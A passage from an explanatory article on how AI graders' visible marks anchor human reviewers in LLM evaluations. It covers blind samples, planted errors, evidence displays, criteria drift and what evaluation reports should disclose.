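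In the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave the rating that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. But when the first group then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change it, the share whose final answer was right fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

Only 25 of the 150 participants agreed with the AI's wrong rating, although *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites the experiment as evidence that showing the machine's answer first usually leads to blind agreement. Of the 74 who judged before seeing the AI's rating, 10 ended up with that rating and 32 chose "medium". Counting accepted suggestions would therefore have missed most of the harm to people's ratings.

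A second experiment, with 260 people and a scale from 0 to 100, gave similar results. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18, and those who had seen a wrong AI rating gave 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Again, the advantage of judging first disappeared once everyone had seen the AI's rating.

Other research is more favourable to the final answer, given after seeing the algorithm's assessment. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they judged both before and after seeing that assessment. A developer testing a grader should still use the first answer, though the final one may be better for other purposes, such as publishing a dataset.

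This design takes as much work as labelling everything from scratch, plus the time for a second look. It can also fail gradually if reviewers see the grader's mark after each item, because they may learn which marks the grader tends to give. Revealing the marks only at the end of a batch avoids this.

### A random blind sample

Hiding the grader's mark from reviewers on a random share of the items takes less work. Dietz and colleagues suggest measuring how far people defer to a model by comparing fully manual labels with model labels that people have verified, and a blind sample makes this comparison possible within an ordinary project.

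Suppose the company from the first example hides the model's mark on 200 of the 1,000 medical answers and shows it on the other 800. The nurse disagrees with the model on 52 of the 200 (26%) and on 48 of the 800 (6%). Rearranging the earlier formula gives

adoption rate = 1 − (disagreement with marks shown / disagreement with marks hidden) = 1 − 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.77.

The 95% margin of error is about 0.08, so the nurse is clearly anchoring. The 200 blind labels also show that the model agrees with the nurse's independent judgement 74% of the time, give or take 6 points. The other 800 labels add nothing to that estimate.

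The right sample size depends mainly on how often the reviewer disagrees with the grader, because agreements reveal little about the adoption rate. The table assumes a true adoption rate of 0.5 and enough reviewed labels that chance hardly affects their disagreement rate.

| Disagreement with marks hidden | Blind labels for a margin of ±0.2 | Blind labels for a margin of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 100 | about 380 |
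| 10% | about 220 | about 860 |
| 5% | about 460 | about 1,830 |
| 2% | about 1,180 | about 4,700 |

A very accurate grader therefore needs a large blind sample. The wider margin is often enough, because it still separates an adoption rate of 0.5 from one near zero. If working from scratch takes 1.7 times as long as correcting, as it did for the Czech annotators, hiding a fifth of the marks adds 14% to the total time.

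Each batch needs its own blind items, because the adoption rate can change with the reviewer's opinion of the grader. If the nurse changed 4% of the marks in the next batch, the earlier rate of 0.77 would imply a real disagreement of about 17%, but that estimate would be wrong if the rate had changed. The form should also mix blind and visible items at random. If the nurse did all the blind items first, practice or a change in standards could look like anchoring.

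An expert who has seen neither the grader's marks nor the reviewers' labels could check whether seeing the marks made the labels better or worse, which a blind sample alone doesn't show. The expert would judge a random selection of items from both the blind group and the group reviewed with the marks visible. The selection has to include items on which the reviewer and the grader agree, because both can be wrong, just as laboratories should retest some samples on which two tests agree.

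### Planted errors

Developers can also check whether reviewers are paying attention by giving them some marks that are known to be wrong. Dietz and colleagues propose inserting flipped labels at random and rewarding reviewers who catch them. The *Human review* guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that reviewers contribute something.

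PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to the medical information service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

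A planted error is useful only if it is about as hard to find as the grader's real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers. The errors in the first set were so basic that the models found them easily. Making good ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes.

People can also pay attention and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty without any warning. Participants who missed the silent faults were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the fault.

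Estimating how many real errors remain from easy planted ones can therefore produce a large underestimate. Suppose reviewers catch 82% of the planted errors, all of them slips such as confused digits, and find 31 of the grader's own errors. The developer might conclude that the grader made about 38 errors. But if the grader's errors are conceptual and reviewers catch only 31% of those, as in the experiment with emissions tables, it made about 100.

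Planted errors also increase the share of wrong marks that reviewers see, which may make reviewers more suspicious than usual. Someone has to establish the right answer for each planted item beforehand and remove the false mark afterwards. Because planted items need a clear right answer, they can't measure how far the AI's marks sway reviewers on debatable items.

### Reviewing only what independent systems agree on

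Berzak and colleagues proposed having people review the analyses on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. They did not test this, but it follows from their finding that most of the loss in quality came from people approving an answer that only one parser gave. The two parsers disagreed on 13% of words, so people would have had to annotate only those from scratch. At the Czech annotators' speeds, this would take about 9% longer than reviewing everything, though the disputed words are probably harder than average.

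The same approach could work for graders. In the earlier example, grader G is right on 80% of 1,000 outputs, R is right on 85%, and reviewers adopt half of the errors they see. Suppose there is also a third grader, T, which is right on 85% and whose errors are unrelated to G's or R's, and that reviewers now see a mark only when G and R agree.

| Grader | True accuracy | Reviewers see all of G's marks | Reviewers see shared marks; G and R share 30 errors | Reviewers see shared marks; G and R share 130 errors |
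|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 80% | 90% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| R | 85% | 78% | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| T | 85% | 78% | 84.0% | 80.5% |

When reviewers adopt errors that G and R share, both graders' scores rise by the same amount, so R keeps its 5-point lead. But T, which was added later, appears worse than R although it is just as good, and it appears worse than G too when G and R share most of their errors. The design is therefore safe for comparing the graders that supplied the marks but risky for evaluating graders added later. It also requires graders that rarely make the same mistakes, which may be hard to find among language models.

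### Suggestions from an unrelated model

A project that can't collect many blind labels can at least avoid taking suggestions from the system it is testing. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, building the reference from a different parser's output removed about 60% of the bias, even though both parsers were trained on the same sentences.

Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. They warn that this may not remove the bias, because different families learn from overlapping text. They consider it safer to take a majority vote of several models, leaving out any related to the system being scored. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues suggest training or fine-tuning models on different data so that their judgements overlap less.

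How much models overlap seems to depend on the task. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that models differed surprisingly in which errors they caught in scientific papers, whereas the panel of nine graders described earlier was equivalent to only about two independent graders. A developer can measure the overlap on a blind sample by counting how often the suggesting model and the tested system make the same mistake.

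Suggestions from even an unrelated model add errors to the labels. If reviewers adopted half of the errors of an unrelated model that is right 85% of the time, G would appear 75.5% accurate and R 79.8%. Both figures are too low, but R stays ahead by about 4 points. The labels may be accurate enough to choose between G and R, but they would greatly overstate the accuracy of the model that made the suggestions.

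### People choose the facts and the model finds them

Another option is to divide the work so that reviewers never judge a machine's verdict. An expert writes the answer key, and a model matches the facts in the key to the answers. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends this because the expert decides what matters and the model does the repetitive reading.

Writing answer keys from scratch can save a lot of time when there are many answers. Faggioli and colleagues report that one past TREC evaluation took more than 700 hours of human work to judge 86,000 documents for 50 topics. At the 2024 track's pace of 2.5 hours per topic, writing answer keys for 50 topics would take 125 hours, and a model could apply them to any number of later answers. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

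The expert should write the list before seeing a draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions in the AI-written replies. Language models are also poor at noticing what is missing. The paper tested five kinds of remedy, including rewording the prompt and taking more votes, on models that check clinical notes, and none made the models reliable.

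A list of facts made by people can still fail if a language model could have guessed it. Dietz and colleagues propose having a model predict the list, then checking whether using the predicted list changes the ranking of systems. A model's matching of facts also needs checking against blind human labels, because GPT-4.1 gave more credit than people did when it matched the same facts in the 2025 track. A list of facts also can't capture qualities such as tone.

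### Warnings

Warning reviewers about anchoring takes little effort, but it doesn't seem to help much. In Akter and colleagues' study of school improvement plans, an explicit warning lowered the analysts' agreement with the model by just 2 percentage points. The study had only six analysts, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The analysts also worked faster with the warning, at 90 words a minute compared with 71 when they saw suggestions without one. Akter and colleagues suspect that the analysts were anchoring despite the warning. But everyone did the plans with the warning last, so practice could explain the speed.

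### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Changing what reviewers see seems to help more. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people recruited online to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, written out its reasoning and given a verdict with a confidence level. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had little confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

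Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 79.3% and 64.0%. The second increase could be due to chance, but the evidence did no harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised the first figure to 86%, but where the AI was wrong, it made raters significantly less accurate than those without help. All groups had seen several warnings that the AI's output could be misleading.

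These figures imply that seeing the evidence raised people's agreement with the AI only from about 58% to 62%, an adoption rate of roughly 0.09. The whole increase came from sentences the AI had judged correctly. The labels are still not fully independent of the AI, because it chose the quotations and could have left out contrary evidence.

Other experiments had similar results. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023) compared retrieved passages with ChatGPT's explanations and found that people relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted more of the AI's answers when they saw an AI explanation than when they had only the source document, and fewer when they saw retrieved passages. But for lists and summaries, accuracy was slightly lower with either kind of help than with the document alone.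 A few passages may not be enough to check an answer that draws on a whole document.

Giving reviewers both evidence and the AI's explanation may not solve the problem, because those most likely to defer to the AI may turn to the explanation, which is more likely to persuade them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the evidence.

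A clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Evidence can also stop helping as raters gain practice. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, the raters were more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer improved on that, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were unaided. A project that shows reviewers evidence should therefore keep checking whether they are more accurate with it than without it.

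### The case against blind grading

Blind labels are independent but can still be poor. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that people have too little support when they must give a long answer a single score under complex criteria. They overlook things, interpret the criteria differently from one another, and may stop trying because the work is tedious.

Reviewers also change their minds about what counts as good. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine people using a tool that builds automated checks from a user's criteria and grades. One task was to extract the names of people and organisations from social media posts. Two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Five of the nine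 added or reinterpreted criteria in this way, which the paper calls criteria drift.

Criteria drift can bias a comparison even when nobody sees a machine's verdict. If those participants graded one system's outputs before relaxing the rule and another's afterwards, the second system would look better even if its outputs were no better. One remedy is to grade a small mixed sample first, settle the criteria, and then grade everything again in random order. One participant told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

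However, looking at outputs first may lead reviewers to overlook some criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some themes in experts' and lay users' criteria became less common after they reviewed outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Asking experts to write down their criteria before they see any output, and keeping that version, would at least show what they later dropped.

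Suggested criteria could also anchor reviewers. In Shankar and colleagues' study, eight of the nine participants were pleased that the tool's suggestions matched what they wanted. The suggestions may have been good, but people who see a list before making their own can't easily tell what they would have thought of alone.

The strongest argument against relying on unaided people is that models may be better at the task. In Jain and colleagues' first round, the AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote. The best results, at 91.3% accuracy, came from using the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of people with access to the evidence when it wasn't.

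Labels like these are suitable for a dataset, but they are a bad test of the AI that helped make them. People checked only 280 of the sentences. For the other 85%, the labels were the AI's verdicts, and about 125 of those were wrong. Measured against the combined labels, the AI would appear roughly 94% accurate, assuming that its errors on the 280 sentences were unrelated to the raters'. If blind labels are too unreliable to test a model, several people can label each item independently, and an expert can settle the disagreements without seeing the model's answer.

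Agudo and colleagues suggest using a strong model to give a second opinion after a person has decided. This may reveal a mistake, and another person or a committee examines any disagreement. The process could improve the final labels, but like discrepant analysis, it doesn't catch errors that the person and the AI share. The original answers should therefore stay in the records.

### Choosing a design and reporting it

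No arrangement suits every purpose.

| Purpose | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Testing a grader or comparing graders | Independent labels on a random sample, stored before reviewers see any marks |
| Comparing AI systems | Facts chosen by people and matched by a model, or suggestions from a model unrelated to all the systems |
| Making a dataset as accurate as possible | Evidence without a verdict, or a first answer that reviewers can revise after seeing the model's |
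| Labelling a large dataset cheaply | Review where independent systems agree and labels from scratch elsewhere, with a blind sample |
| Monitoring reviewers in daily work | Planted errors of realistic difficulty, with the grader's marks hidden on some items |

Readers can interpret human labels only if they know what the reviewers saw. The ICO advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including when and why they overrode the AI. For an evaluation, a report should also state:

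- what reviewers could see before they answered, such as a mark, a score, an explanation or quotations
- which model and version produced it, and how that model is related to the grader and the systems being scored
- how many labels were blind, how the developer chose those items, and how often people agreed with the grader on them
- who wrote the criteria, whether they had already seen outputs or suggested criteria, and what changed during grading
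- whether rejecting a mark took more work than accepting it, and what share of any planted errors reviewers caught

The company in the example could report most of this in a few sentences. It could say that a nurse marked 1,000 answers, none of them written by the model, and saw the model's mark on 800 of them. It could add that the model matched 94% of the nurse's marks when its own were visible and 74% when they were hidden.
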